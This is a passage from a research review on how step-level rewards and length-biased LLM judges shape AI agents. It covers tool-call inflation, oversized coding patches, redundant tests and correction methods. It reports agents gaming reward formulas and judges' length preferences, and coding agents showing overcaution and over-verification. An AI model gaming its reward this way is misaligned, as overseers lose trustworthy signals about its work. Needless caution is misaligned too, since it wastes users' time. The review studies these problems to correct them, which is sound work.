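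These were random errors, some too high and some too low. A length bias is always in the same direction, so more training does not average it out. In the choice between the 50-line edit worth 25 minutes and the 65-line edit worth 22.75, suppose an unbiased judge makes an independent random error in each score, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 7 minutes, so the judge often prefers the wrong edit in a single comparison. Over 1,000 comparisons, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to about 0.2 minutes. The true difference of 2.25 minutes is then easy to detect, and the agent learns to write 50 lines.

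If the judge also adds 0.3 minutes per line, it favours the longer edit by an average of 2.25 minutes. More comparisons make this wrong result more certain, so the bias changes what the agent learns rather than just slowing its learning, as random errors would.

The distinction is less sharp if the judge makes the same error each time it rates the same state, because an agent can then seek out the overrated states. The gridworld errors seem to have repeated in this way, since the researchers added them to a fixed table of values. But the behaviour such errors favour varies from state to state, while a length bias rewards the same behaviour at every step.

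Real training may fall short of these predictions, because an agent learns only from what it tries. In their loan task, Farquhar and colleagues meant a monitor to penalize summaries that mentioned an applicant's nationality, but in one run they accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded such mentions. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still left nationality out, probably because the model had rarely mentioned it before training. A judge's preference for length is more likely to affect what an agent learns, because the agent's attempts at the same task usually differ in length from the start.

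## What happened when agents were trained on rewards for individual steps and tool calls?

Rewarding individual tool calls has made some agents call tools far more often than needed. The likely cause was how the reward counted calls, since nobody had shown that a judge favoured length. The clearest example of a model exploiting a judge's preference for length involves written instructions rather than agent actions. Training on final answers alone can also multiply tool calls, so a rise in calls does not by itself show that a judge is biased. None of these experiments trained a coding agent on approval of its individual steps.

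### Approving every call that fits the goal

The experiment closest to step approval trained an agent that answers questions about images. In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. They gave it three tools, for cropping images, searching the web by image and searching the web by text.

For each training question, a stronger model listed the facts that the agent needed to get from its tools. An LLM judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, then gave two yes-or-no verdicts on each call. The first was whether the call and the reasoning before it aimed at a listed fact. As in step approval, the judge could make this decision without knowing what the call returned. The second was whether the agent's reasoning after the call contained the fact.

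The full step reward for a question with N listed facts was

R = (0.7·H_info + 0.3·H_goal − 0.3·M − 0.1·D) / N.

H_info is the number of facts the agent extracted, and H_goal is the number it aimed at. M is the number of calls that aimed at no listed fact, and D is the number of repeated calls for the same fact. The agent also earned rewards for a correct answer and a valid format.

In one run, Long and colleagues kept the answer reward and the verdicts on aim but dropped the credit for extracted facts and the penalty for repeats. The agent made more than three times as many calls as it did under the full reward and was far less accurate on search questions.

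| What the reward covered, besides format | Tool calls per question | Accuracy on search questions | Accuracy on visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and aim of each call | 5.36 | 34.6% | 83.4% |
| Correct answer and full step reward | 1.55 | 59.4% | 83.4% |
| Correct answer only | 3.11 | 58.0% | 85.1% |

The answer-only run used about half as many training questions as the other two, so its figures allow only a rough comparison.

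In the run that rewarded aim, the answer reward collapsed after about 100 training steps, while the step reward rose to about 1.6. Image searches increased toward four per question, but cropping settled at the same level as in the runs that also rewarded extracted facts.

One test question asked when the video game *Stray* came out on the Nintendo Switch. The agent trained on aim found the date with its first search, then ran eight more before giving the correct answer. The agent trained on the full reward searched once and answered.

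The judge could have caused this without any preference for length. It was asked whether a search was aimed at a fact, not whether it improved anything, so "yes" was still accurate the ninth time an agent searched for the release date, even though the repeat improved nothing. Under the published formula, each fact earns credit for aim only once, which keeps the step reward below 1. The figure of 1.6 suggests that this run also rewarded repeats, unless it used a different scale.

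Long and colleagues also trained the agent on whole runs, so it could earn more reward by collecting more approvals. Myopic optimization would have removed that incentive.

Crediting extracted facts prevented the collapse but not the repetition. In a sample of 300 runs per model, 4.9% of the original model's calls were redundant. The share was 13.5% after training with credit for extracted facts but no penalty for repeats, and 1.0% after training with the penalty. An LLM judge labeled the calls, and people agreed with 97 of the 100 verdicts they checked on answers and calls.

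### When another attempt costs nothing

Call rates can also rise when no LLM judge scores the calls. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom into, rotate and flip images, and to draw points and lines on them. In the first stage of their method, ToolsRL, a program compares the agent's tool calls with known correct ones, such as a zoom on the object that the question mentions. In the second stage, the agent earns rewards only for correct answers and a valid format.

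The first stage combined two rewards. The global reward was the score of the best call anywhere in the run:

R_global = max(R₁, R₂, …, R_T),

where R_t is the score at step t. The other reward was the score of the one image that the agent named in its answer. Training on the global reward alone led to very high call rates and many redundant calls. Training on the answer-linked reward alone led to few calls, and the average of the two fell in between. Dong and colleagues plotted these rates but did not state the averages.

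They attribute the high rates to the global reward, which they say rewards any call, useful or not. Their formula suggests a slightly different reason. Because it takes the maximum, an exact repeat adds nothing, but a new attempt can't lower the reward and might raise it. Suppose each zoom has an independent 0.3 chance of finding the target, and scores 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.3 for one attempt, 0.66 for three and 0.97 for ten, the maximum number of attempts allowed. With no penalty for calls, the agent should keep trying until it succeeds. The minimum rule in *Stop Summation* has the opposite effect.

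Some of the additional calls were useful, so a high call rate is not enough to show bloat. After both stages, the model whose first stage used only the global reward did best on ChartQA-Pro, a set of questions about charts, with 40.4%. The answer-linked reward led to 37.7% and the combination to 38.8%. On rotated and flipped documents, the combination did best with a score of 77.3, followed by the answer-linked reward with 65.4 and the global reward with 60.3.

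The training data also affected the number of calls. When Dong and colleagues mixed upright documents with rotated and flipped ones in the first stage, the agent later made an average of 6.98 calls per document question and scored 67.1. When they removed the upright documents, it averaged 4.26 calls and scored 79.4.

The agent kept the tool-use habit it learned in the first stage. During the second stage, when nothing rewarded tool use, it still made about three to five calls per question, compared with about one for a model trained on answers from the start. If coding agents behave similarly, they may keep the habits they learned from a biased step reward even if a developer corrects it late in training.

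Dong and colleagues also tried a bonus for any correct run that contained at least one tool call. The number of calls rose modestly, but the agent often made them after giving its answer, when they could no longer affect it.

### Adding a known reward for length

A judge's preference for length is usually hard to measure, but researchers can add a length preference of known strength to a reward. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) did this in *ToolRL* with small models that choose tools and fill in their parameters.

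Longer tasks were first split into single steps. The model saw the history and produced the next step, and a program compared its tool calls with the correct ones. The score ranged from −3 to 3, with another point for the right format. This was close to myopic optimization, since a step's reward never included rewards from later steps. However, the reward measured agreement with a known answer rather than an overseer's forecast.

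Without a reward for length, this training did not consistently increase tool use. Qian and colleagues gave the models a web search tool and tested them on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require several facts. The number of calls per question rose from 0.61 to 1.19 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 1.42 to 1.63 for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 1.77 to 1.32 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 1.25 to 0.89 for Llama-3.2-3B. All four models became more accurate. Rewarding single steps therefore does not necessarily increase the number of calls, at least when the reward is accurate.

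They then added a reward for the length of the reasoning that the model writes before it acts:

R_length = min(L / 512, 1),

where L is the length of the reasoning. The models had rarely written even half of the target length before training. Their reasoning generally grew longer, especially in the Qwen models, but their results on a benchmark of tool use did not consistently improve.

| Model | Overall accuracy without length reward | With length reward | Irrelevant tools rejected without length reward | With length reward |
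|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20% | 33.23% | 56.44% | 4.52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98% | 48.89% | 84.85% | 71.22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10% | 44.98% | 62.23% | 63.76% |

The last two columns cover requests for which none of the available tools was suitable. After training with the length reward, the smallest model almost always called one anyway. Rewarding longer reasoning may have led to needless calls, although it did not reward calls directly. But the same model rejected only 18.09% of irrelevant tools after training with a different algorithm and no length reward. The ability to reject unsuitable tools therefore seems fragile, and the length reward may not fully explain the drop.

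Qian and colleagues also tried a length target that doubled during training. With it, all three models were less accurate than without any length reward, at 28.51%, 48.24% and 43.15% in the order of the table.

This is good evidence that a model can learn a preference for length from a step reward, because the researchers chose the preference and compared training with and without it. However, the preference applied to reasoning, and other people don't have to maintain extra reasoning as they do extra code. The experiment does not show how quickly patches would grow under a similar reward.

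### Learning a judge's preference for longer text

In *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), the preference for length came from an LLM judge. The models wrote practical instructions, such as how to make glazed nuts in a slow cooker. Each prompt gave the goal, the materials and the required number of steps. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, read the whole procedure and gave a single verdict on whether it contained a failure that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. The experiment involved neither approval of individual steps nor agent actions.

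Chang and colleagues noticed that making a procedure wordier could raise its score, even when they tried not to add information, so in their main training runs they added a reward for staying close to the length of a reference procedure. Preliminary runs without this reward produced longer texts and much higher scores.

| Model | Score before training | Score with length control | Score without length control | Length with control, relative to reference | Length without control |
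|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 43.5% | 54.4% | 1.01 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 48.6% | 67.0% | 1.00 | 1.53 |

Because the task fixed the number of steps, the added text probably made the steps longer. An agent rewarded for each edit could similarly make its edits longer.

Chang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to length gaming, and another of their results allows a rough check. In procedures by seven other models, they found that each additional percentage point of relative length went with about 1.5% higher odds of passing, with the topic, number of steps and number of materials held constant. If the same relationship applied to the trained models, an increase in relative length from 1.01 to 1.34 would raise the smaller model's score from 43.5% to about 56%, compared with its actual score of 54.4%. An increase from 1.00 to 1.53 would raise the larger model's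 score from 48.6% to about 68%, compared with its actual score of 67.0%.

The ordinary relationship between length and score could therefore account for the whole difference. But that relationship may not be entirely bias, because a longer step can include a cooking time or a temperature, and the judge is right to fail a procedure that leaves out something essential. Chang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rescore the models trained with length control, and the gains persisted. They did not report doing this for the longer texts, so some of the additional gain could be a real improvement.

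### More calls without a step reward

Agents can also learn to make more tool calls when training doesn't score individual steps. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. After an initial stage of imitation, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The number of turns with a tool call rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem.

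Zeng and colleagues explain this with a simple rule. Let P_tool and P_own be the chances of a correct answer with and without the tool, and C_tool and C_own the costs of the two approaches. Using the tool is worthwhile if

P_tool − P_own > (λ/R)·(C_tool − C_own),

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. When λ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so even a gain of one in ten thousand justifies a call. A reward for final answers that ignores time can therefore produce the same excess of checks as a judge that ignores time.

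Some of the growth in tool calls probably helped. The full training raised accuracy from 60.7% to 92.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 10.4% to 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. But many of the calls were unnecessary. Further training with a small penalty per call reduced the average on three test sets from 5.1 turns to 1.7, while average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Accuracy fell more on the 2024 AIME, from 40.0% to 35.8%.

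Rewarding a model only for its final answers doesn't always increase tool use. The model Dong and colleagues trained this way stayed near one tool call per question, apparently because it tended to reason in text instead. Whether tool use rises or falls seems to depend on the task, the tools and what the model did before training.

### What is missing for coding agents

A decisive experiment would train a coding agent on a judge's approval of each step, then measure how much of its patches, tests and repeated checks was bloat. Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment had some of these elements, but it controlled for the number of tests and the length of the code, which suppressed the growth that would need to be measured.

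Long and colleagues' agent is a useful comparison for a coding agent that keeps running the same test, because a judge might correctly approve each run as relevant. It is a poor comparison for an agent that writes oversized patches, because unneeded code stays in the codebase and a needless search does not.

*How2Everything* is a closer analogy for oversized edits because its models could raise their scores by making each step longer. However, its judge favoured longer text, while Faros's judge did not favour padded patches.

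Finding the cause of any growth in patch length would require at least three versions of the agent. The first would be trained only on whether the finished code works, the second on a judge's approval of each step, and the third on the same judge's approval with its measured preference for length removed. If patches grew as much in the first version as in the second, the judge would not be the cause. If they grew only in the second, the judge's preference for length would be the likely cause. If they grew equally in the second and third, the cause would more likely be something else about step approval, such as a failure to account for the time each step takes.

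## Are today's coding agents bloated or overcautious, and is judging the cause?

Coding agents write larger patches than human developers, but on ordinary bug fixes most of the extra edits are tests and documentation. Whether the agents' code itself contains more unnecessary material than developers' code depends on how one treats unrequested behavior. Evidence of overcaution comes mainly from one company's advice to its customers, which does not include how often it occurs. The studies of finished agents did not vary how the models were trained, so they cannot show whether judges caused these behaviors.

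### Removing one block at a time

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, all working through GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of these, 6,728 fixed bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 932 solved tasks from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

The researchers split each patch into units, which are unbroken blocks of changed lines. They restored the original lines of one unit at a time and reran the tests that decide whether the task is solved. A unit is needed if its removal makes a test fail. Their main measure covers only units of code, leaving out tests, documentation and comments:

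needed share = (code units whose removal makes a test fail) / (all code units in the patch).

In their example, a date parser should return nothing for an empty string. An agent makes four changes: the fix, a type check, a line of debug logging and a renamed variable. The test fails only when the fix is removed, so the needed share is 1/4.

The size of an agent's patch relative to the developer's depends heavily on which lines one counts.

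| Lines counted on SWE-bench Verified | Agent's lines relative to developer's, median model | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.33 | 0.94 to 5.10 |
| All except test files | 1.09 | 0.79 to 2.03 |
| Code only | 0.86 | 0.72 to 1.36 |

The figure of 2.33 exaggerates the difference because an agent's patch includes any tests the agent wrote, while SWE-bench stores a developer's tests separately from the source patch used in this comparison.

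Goel and colleagues also sorted the surplus edits by type. Surplus edits include unneeded units and all changes to tests, which this method cannot grade. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the surplus edits were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and the rest comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, where most tasks add a feature, 58% were code.

### How much of the code is unneeded?

On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code units in agents' patches were unneeded, compared with 14% in developers' patches. Eleven models left less unneeded code than developers did, and four showed no significant difference. The other three, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, left more. On DeepSWE, the averages were 20% for agents and 21.5% for developers, and no model left significantly less unneeded code than developers did.

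The average of 11% is low partly because more than half of the agents' patches contain only one code unit, which always counts as needed. Across all patches combined, about 26% of the agents' units and 33% of the developers' were unneeded.

Tests also miss some behavior that matters, so Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the changed code. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the unit, and on the developer's patch. This gave them two broader standards for what is needed.

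| A unit is needed if its removal makes a test fail, or if it | Agents' unneeded share | Developers' unneeded share | Models with less unneeded code than developers | Models with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (tests only) | 11.3% | 13.6% | 11 | 3 |
| changes behavior in the same way as the developer's patch | 7.5% | 3.0% | 0 | 12 |
| changes behavior in any way | 2.2% | 3.0% | 14 | 1 |

The middle standard reverses the comparison, but it favors developers by construction. A developer's patch always matches itself, so every unit in it that changes behavior counts as needed, while an agent's unit counts only if it matches the developer's choice.

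The dispute is therefore about code that does more than was requested. Goel and colleagues probed 3,559 units of agent code that could be removed without failing a test. Of these, 89% changed the program's behavior, for example by raising or suppressing an exception on a similar input. For 45% of the units, the developer's patch behaved as if the unit were absent. A maintainer might welcome some of these additions and delete others, but the researchers have not yet collected human judgments on this.

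### How a longer patch can contain little unneeded code

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built Plan-RewardBench, reached a less favorable conclusion in *Position*. They argue that research on coding agents neglects the people who have to check the code. They took successful SWE-bench Verified patches, removed tests, new files and everything not written in Python, and divided each patch's length in characters by the length of the developer's patch.

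The average ratio was consistently high and tended to be higher for newer models. For every model, more than 15% of patches were over 1.5 times as long as the developer's.

Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a developer's patches for two bugs are 100 and 1,000 characters long, and an agent's are 400 and 700. The agent's ratios are 4 and 0.7, which average 2.35, although the agent and the developer each wrote 1,100 characters in total. Wang and colleagues averaged ratios this way, so short fixes count heavily. For each model, Goel and colleagues divided the agent's total lines by the developers' total. Their median per-task ratio was 1.00.

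Needed code can also be wordy. If an agent writes a five-line loop where one line would do, removing the loop breaks the fix, so the whole unit counts as needed. A measure of length includes the four extra lines, as well as comments inside Python files, which Goel and colleagues excluded from their code units.

The rise with release date is harder to reconcile. Goel and colleagues did not test for a trend, but their figures allow a rough comparison of older and newer models in the same family.

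| Family | Versions | Code lines relative to developers' | Unneeded code units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 4.5 → 5.5 | 1.15 → 0.81 | 12.7% → 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5 → 5.5 | 0.86 → 0.72 | 7.8% → 7.1% |
| Claude Opus | 4.8 → 5.5 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 8.8% → 10.0% |
| GPT Sol | 5.6 → 6.1 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 7.6% → 11.3% |
| GPT Luna | 5.6 → 6 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 5.4% → 7.9% |
| Gemini Flash | 3.6 → 3.8 | 1.36 → 1.32 | 20.9% → 23.5% |

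Relative code size rose in only one of the six families. The unneeded share rose in four, but the 95% intervals for the older and newer model overlap in every family. Each model's figures also cover only the tasks it solved. These results are weak evidence that the growth has stopped, and they don't contradict growth among earlier models.

### Asking judges to explain long patches

Wang and colleagues had two judges, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, explain why some successful patches were longer than the developer's. A judge could give several reasons for one patch.

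| Reason | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|
| Verbose code, such as needless intermediate variables | About 60% |
| Scope creep | 50–65% |
| Overly defensive code | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | 20–30% |
| Needless abstraction | About 10% |

The instructions made some of these answers almost inevitable. They described the developer's patch as minimal and optimal and required judges to give at least one reason from a list of faults, so a judge could not answer that the extra code was worth having. Changing a function that the developer had left alone counted as scope creep, even if the change was an equally good fix.

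The shares therefore describe how the longer patches differ from the developers' patches, but don't measure how often a judge would object to the difference unprompted. A model that calls a patch verbose under these instructions might still score it above the shorter one when a developer asks which is better.

Judges find less unneeded code when they have no reference patch. Goel and colleagues gave models their own successful patches, or sometimes a sibling model's, and asked them to justify each block and drop any they couldn't justify. When behavior was compared with that of the developer's patch, 66% of the code units the models dropped were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of all the unneeded units. A judge that can recognize some unneeded code may therefore still approve most of it.

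### Do more tests help?

Since tests make up most of the surplus on SWE-bench Verified, it matters whether they are padding. Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 small faults into the agents' patched code across 271 tasks. The tests that agents added caught 68% of the faults, compared with 46% for the repository's existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 faults that the benchmark's tests missed.

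Many of these tests would therefore be useful to a maintainer, but some exist only because the patch also added unneeded code. In patches that contained both added tests and unneeded code, 38% of the test units referred to something found only in the unneeded code.

A test can protect the code later without helping the agent fix the current bug. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the immediate benefit. They compared six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

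Those two models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four models. They told two to write at least one new test file and two to write none.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks where the model changed its behavior as told | Tasks solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
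| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant, but the tests may still have helped. Kimi's true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. In the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed. Some of these changes are due to chance, since GPT-5.2 gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others. For some models, the two sets of runs also used different software versions.

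Agents told not to create test files could still run the repository's tests or short commands, so the comparison is between two ways of checking. Many of the new test files also did little automatic checking. On solved tasks where it created test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and only five that checked one.

Existing tests may provide more information. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes TestPrune, a tool that uses a language model to predict which functions are at fault, then selects a small set of the repository's tests that run those functions. It selected an average of nine tests from suites of thousands. These took 52 seconds to run, compared with almost 24 minutes for a full suite.

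With the selected tests, three repair systems solved 8.0% to 12.9% more tasks in relative terms. For the two that were agents, the average cost per task also fell by 8% to 23%. In one case, an agent's first patch broke the handling of an empty directory. A selected test failed, and the agent corrected its patch.

These results come from older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the gain may be smaller today. They fit the earlier point about independent checks, because someone else wrote these tests before the bug appeared.

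### Signs of overcaution

Counting test runs is a start toward measuring repeated checks. In tasks where the agents in Chen, Peng and colleagues' study created test files, they ran those files an average of 4.8 times per solved task and 6.5 times per failed task, or about 1.4 and 1.7 runs per file. These counts don't measure redundant checks, because they don't show whether the code changed between runs, and a rerun after an edit can be useful.

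Goel and colleagues found that agents kept editing in 62% of the runs where their own tests had passed. The researchers graded the patches as they stood when the agent's tests first passed, and 97% already solved the task. Among those, the later edits altered the code in only 208 of 2,939 cases. In 1,472 cases they changed only tests, documentation or configuration, and in the remaining 1,259 they cancelled each other out.

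Much of this later work looks unnecessary in hindsight, but the agents could not see the benchmark's tests, and in 83 runs the early patch would have failed them. The study also included only successful runs, so it excluded any in which an agent kept editing and broke a working patch.

Anthropic warns users of its Claude models about excessive thoroughness. Its *Prompting best practices* explains that Claude Opus 4.6 explores more before starting work than earlier models did, and may gather extensive context that nobody requested. For later models, it lists differences in "task scope and over-verification" for Claude Opus 5, and in approvals and "caution that builds up" for Claude Fable 5.2. These entries show which behaviors Anthropic thinks users may need to manage, but not how common those behaviors are.

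Other guidance concerns bloat in the code. In 2025, Anthropic said its Claude 4 models might create extra files for testing, but noted that these files can improve results. A third-party library reproduces what it presents as Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt* for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt tells the model not to add unrequested features or handling for errors that cannot occur. If the copy is accurate, Anthropic saw much the same faults that Wang and colleagues' judges listed.

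Benchmarks such as SWE-bench cannot measure needless requests for confirmation, because they include no user to answer. A suitable test would give the agent tasks whose risk is known and record how often it asked permission for the safe ones. It would also need risky tasks, since an agent that never asked would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Causes other than judges

Goel and colleagues found that most unneeded code (83%) entered the patch as part of the fix. Leftover debugging work accounted for only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code units. Stopping earlier would help little. When the researchers ended runs as soon as the agent's own tests passed, the needed share of code in those patches rose only from 70% to 71%.

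The software around the model also had little effect on unneeded code. When three models solved the same SWE-bench tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of code that was needed changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. The effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a task, can still affect other kinds of bloat. Anthropic advises customers to lower it if their agents explore too much.

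Instructions clearly affect test writing and tool calls. By adding a few sentences of instructions, Chen, Peng and colleagues got agents to start or stop writing tests in many tasks. Anthropic warns that telling a model to use a tool whenever it is in doubt causes too many calls. The standard instructions for mini-SWE-agent recommend testing edge cases to make the fix robust. Wang and colleagues studied patches that it produced, so this advice may have led to some of the defensive code that their judges flagged.

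It is less clear that instructions can fix the problem. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking for minimal patches barely reduced their size. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models without a measurable loss on its coding evaluations, and concluded that it had been constraining the agent too much. However, a score for solved tasks doesn't necessarily show whether the patches became larger or smaller.

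Training must explain some of the differences between models. In the same agent program, GPT-6 Astra changed test files in all 400 of its successful SWE-bench patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367. Training could produce such a difference in several ways without an LLM judge.

Training only on whether the finished code passes hidden tests could encourage extra safeguards, much as rewarding only final answers encouraged extra tool calls in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. This explanation fits the unneeded code, most of which changes behavior, but it fits added tests and documentation less well. SWE-bench resets test files before grading, so training that graded code the same way would not directly reward new tests.

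Imitation more naturally explains the tests and documentation, because developers' contributions often include both. Developers also write code that no test needs, so a model trained on their patches would probably do the same. Goel and colleagues recommend removing unneeded units from example runs before training on them, but they did not test whether this helps.

Human preferences could have a similar effect. Mittal and colleagues' uncertain results for edits suggest that developers value documented edits more than some judges do. If so, training on developers' choices might produce more comments than training on those judges' verdicts.

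### The missing link to judges

Training with a judge that favors thorough-looking work could also lead agents to add tests, write defensive code and repeat checks. But Goel and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Chen, Peng and colleagues studied finished models and did not trace the models' habits to the rewards used in training.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge that grew more lenient as Moon and colleagues padded programs, and its successors left the most unneeded code. These results don't establish that judging caused the unneeded code, because a model's preferences as a judge need not match its habits as a programmer, and neither study shows that Google trained the later models on the earlier one's verdicts.

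Other judges would push agents in the opposite direction. For example, training an agent on the scores of Faros's judge would have discouraged much of the defensive code that Wang and colleagues' judges criticized.

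## How can the preference for length be removed without punishing careful work?

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the judge's score for every check, tool call or line, but the right amount is hard to choose. In the earlier example, if the judge ignores the two minutes each check takes, an agent allowed three checks will run all three, although the third is not worth the time.

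| Deduction per check | First check | Second check | Third check | Checks the agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 0.3 | −1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.6 | −0.7 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.4 | −7.7 | −9.5 | 0 |

Subtracting 2 restores the right choice, but subtracting 3 also removes the useful second check. Any deduction between about 0.5 and 2.3 would work here, so the developer doesn't need to know the exact cost. But only the true cost of 2 gives the right answer for every task, no matter how long a missed bug would take to repair.

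A fixed deduction cannot correct a judge that overlooks earlier results. Suppose the judge gives every rerun of the first test the same 9.6 points it gave the first run. The deduction would have to exceed 9.6 to stop the reruns, so it would also stop the first run. The judge has to take those earlier results into account.

For edits, too much correction can do as much harm as the bias. In the earlier model, a judge that overrates each line by 0.3 minutes makes the agent write 65 lines where 50 would be best, which loses 2.25 minutes. If the judge's bias is β minutes per line and the developer subtracts α, the loss is

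(β − α)² / (2b),

where b is the amount by which each further line is worth less than the one before. With b = 0.02, a deduction of 0.3 brings the edit back to 50 lines. A deduction of 0.6 shrinks it to 35 lines and again loses 2.25 minutes. A deduction therefore helps only if it is less than twice the bias. The length reward in *How2Everything* discourages texts that are too short as well as too long, but it needs a reference text of the right length.

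### Estimating the bias in step scores

Choosing a deduction for length requires measuring the bias. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured it in process reward models for mathematics, which score individual solution steps. They lengthened steps by duplicating text or having a language model reword them, without changing their meaning or correctness. The same reward model consistently scored the longer versions higher.

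Their corrected score for a step is

r* = r·B − c·B − α·ℓ.

Here r is the original score, ℓ is the length of the step in tokens, and α is a fixed penalty per token. A second model, the bias estimator, learns to recognise wordy writing and outputs B, a number between 0 and 1. The constant c sets the weight of B.

The first two terms of the formula equal (r − c)·B, so a higher estimate B lowers a step's score if r is below c and raises it if r is above c. Zheng and colleagues simplify this when they describe it as subtracting the part of the score that comes from length.

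In the full version, the two models train together. Random noise in the estimator's input makes it harder for the estimator to rely on the step's meaning. Training rewards the estimator for tracking length and penalizes the reward model for doing the same. Training also requires r·B to predict whether the step is correct.

The researchers tested the scores by choosing the best of 16 solutions to each problem. They rated each solution by its lowest-scoring step, following the minimum rule. The table gives averages over two sets of mathematics problems.

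| Model that wrote the solutions | Accuracy with original scores | Accuracy with price per token only | Change in length | Accuracy with full method | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 57.9% | 58.2% | −10% | 61.5% | −41% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2% | 48.4% | −14% | 49.3% | −31% |
| Muggle-Math-13B | 44.8% | 44.7% | −6% | 45.9% | −21% |

The fixed length penalty made the chosen solutions shorter and left accuracy almost unchanged. The full method shortened them further and raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.6 points, so the original scores' preference for length had sometimes led to wrong choices.

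Penalizing every correlation between score and length could still punish careful work, because a difficult step may need more words. Zheng and colleagues limit this risk by training on steps already labelled correct or incorrect. A judge of code edits trained the same way but without such labels might underrate a patch that is long because the fault it fixes spans many files. The method corrects a preference for length itself, and these results come only from reasoning text.

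### Asking whether a call was necessary

A judge can also decide call by call whether the agent needed the tool. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach on agents that had learned to call tools for the wrong reason. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter helps. They attached an irrelevant marker, such as a made-up web index number, to every factual question.

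The agent learned to search when it saw the web index marker. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it searched in 40.1% of cases with the marker and 0.9% without it. Markers associated with programming had much less effect on how often it used Python. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the agent had learned to search well but had made little progress on mathematics.

They then had GPT-5 Nano label each call as necessary or not. The new reward was

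R = R_task − 0.5·m,

where R_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and m is the number of needless calls. Necessary calls earn nothing extra, so the agent cannot gain by making more of them. With this reward, the search rate on GSM8K was 0.2% with or without the marker. Accuracy on problems with the marker rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

The judge saw the question, the tool and the agent's input to it, but not what the call returned. It could therefore give its verdict before the call ran, as step approval requires. It did not see the earlier calls either, so it could reject a call to the wrong tool but could not recognise a repeated search.

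Yang and colleagues' definition of a "necessary" call is too strict for checks, because it includes only calls without which a competent model could not answer correctly. In the three-check example, the edit is already right 80% of the time, so a judge using this definition might penalize even the first check, which is worth 7.6 minutes. Two such penalties would cancel the whole reward for a correct result. A developer who wants to keep worthwhile checks would have to ask instead whether a call is likely to save more time than it takes.

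### A budget with some slack

Another approach gives the agent a budget for the whole task, so no judge has to assess each call. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models to use 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a file system. Part of their reward measured how many of the required calls the model had made. That part alone would encourage extra calls, much as the global reward in ToolsRL did.

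They added an efficiency term:

R_eff = −0.5·max(0, n − B) / B.

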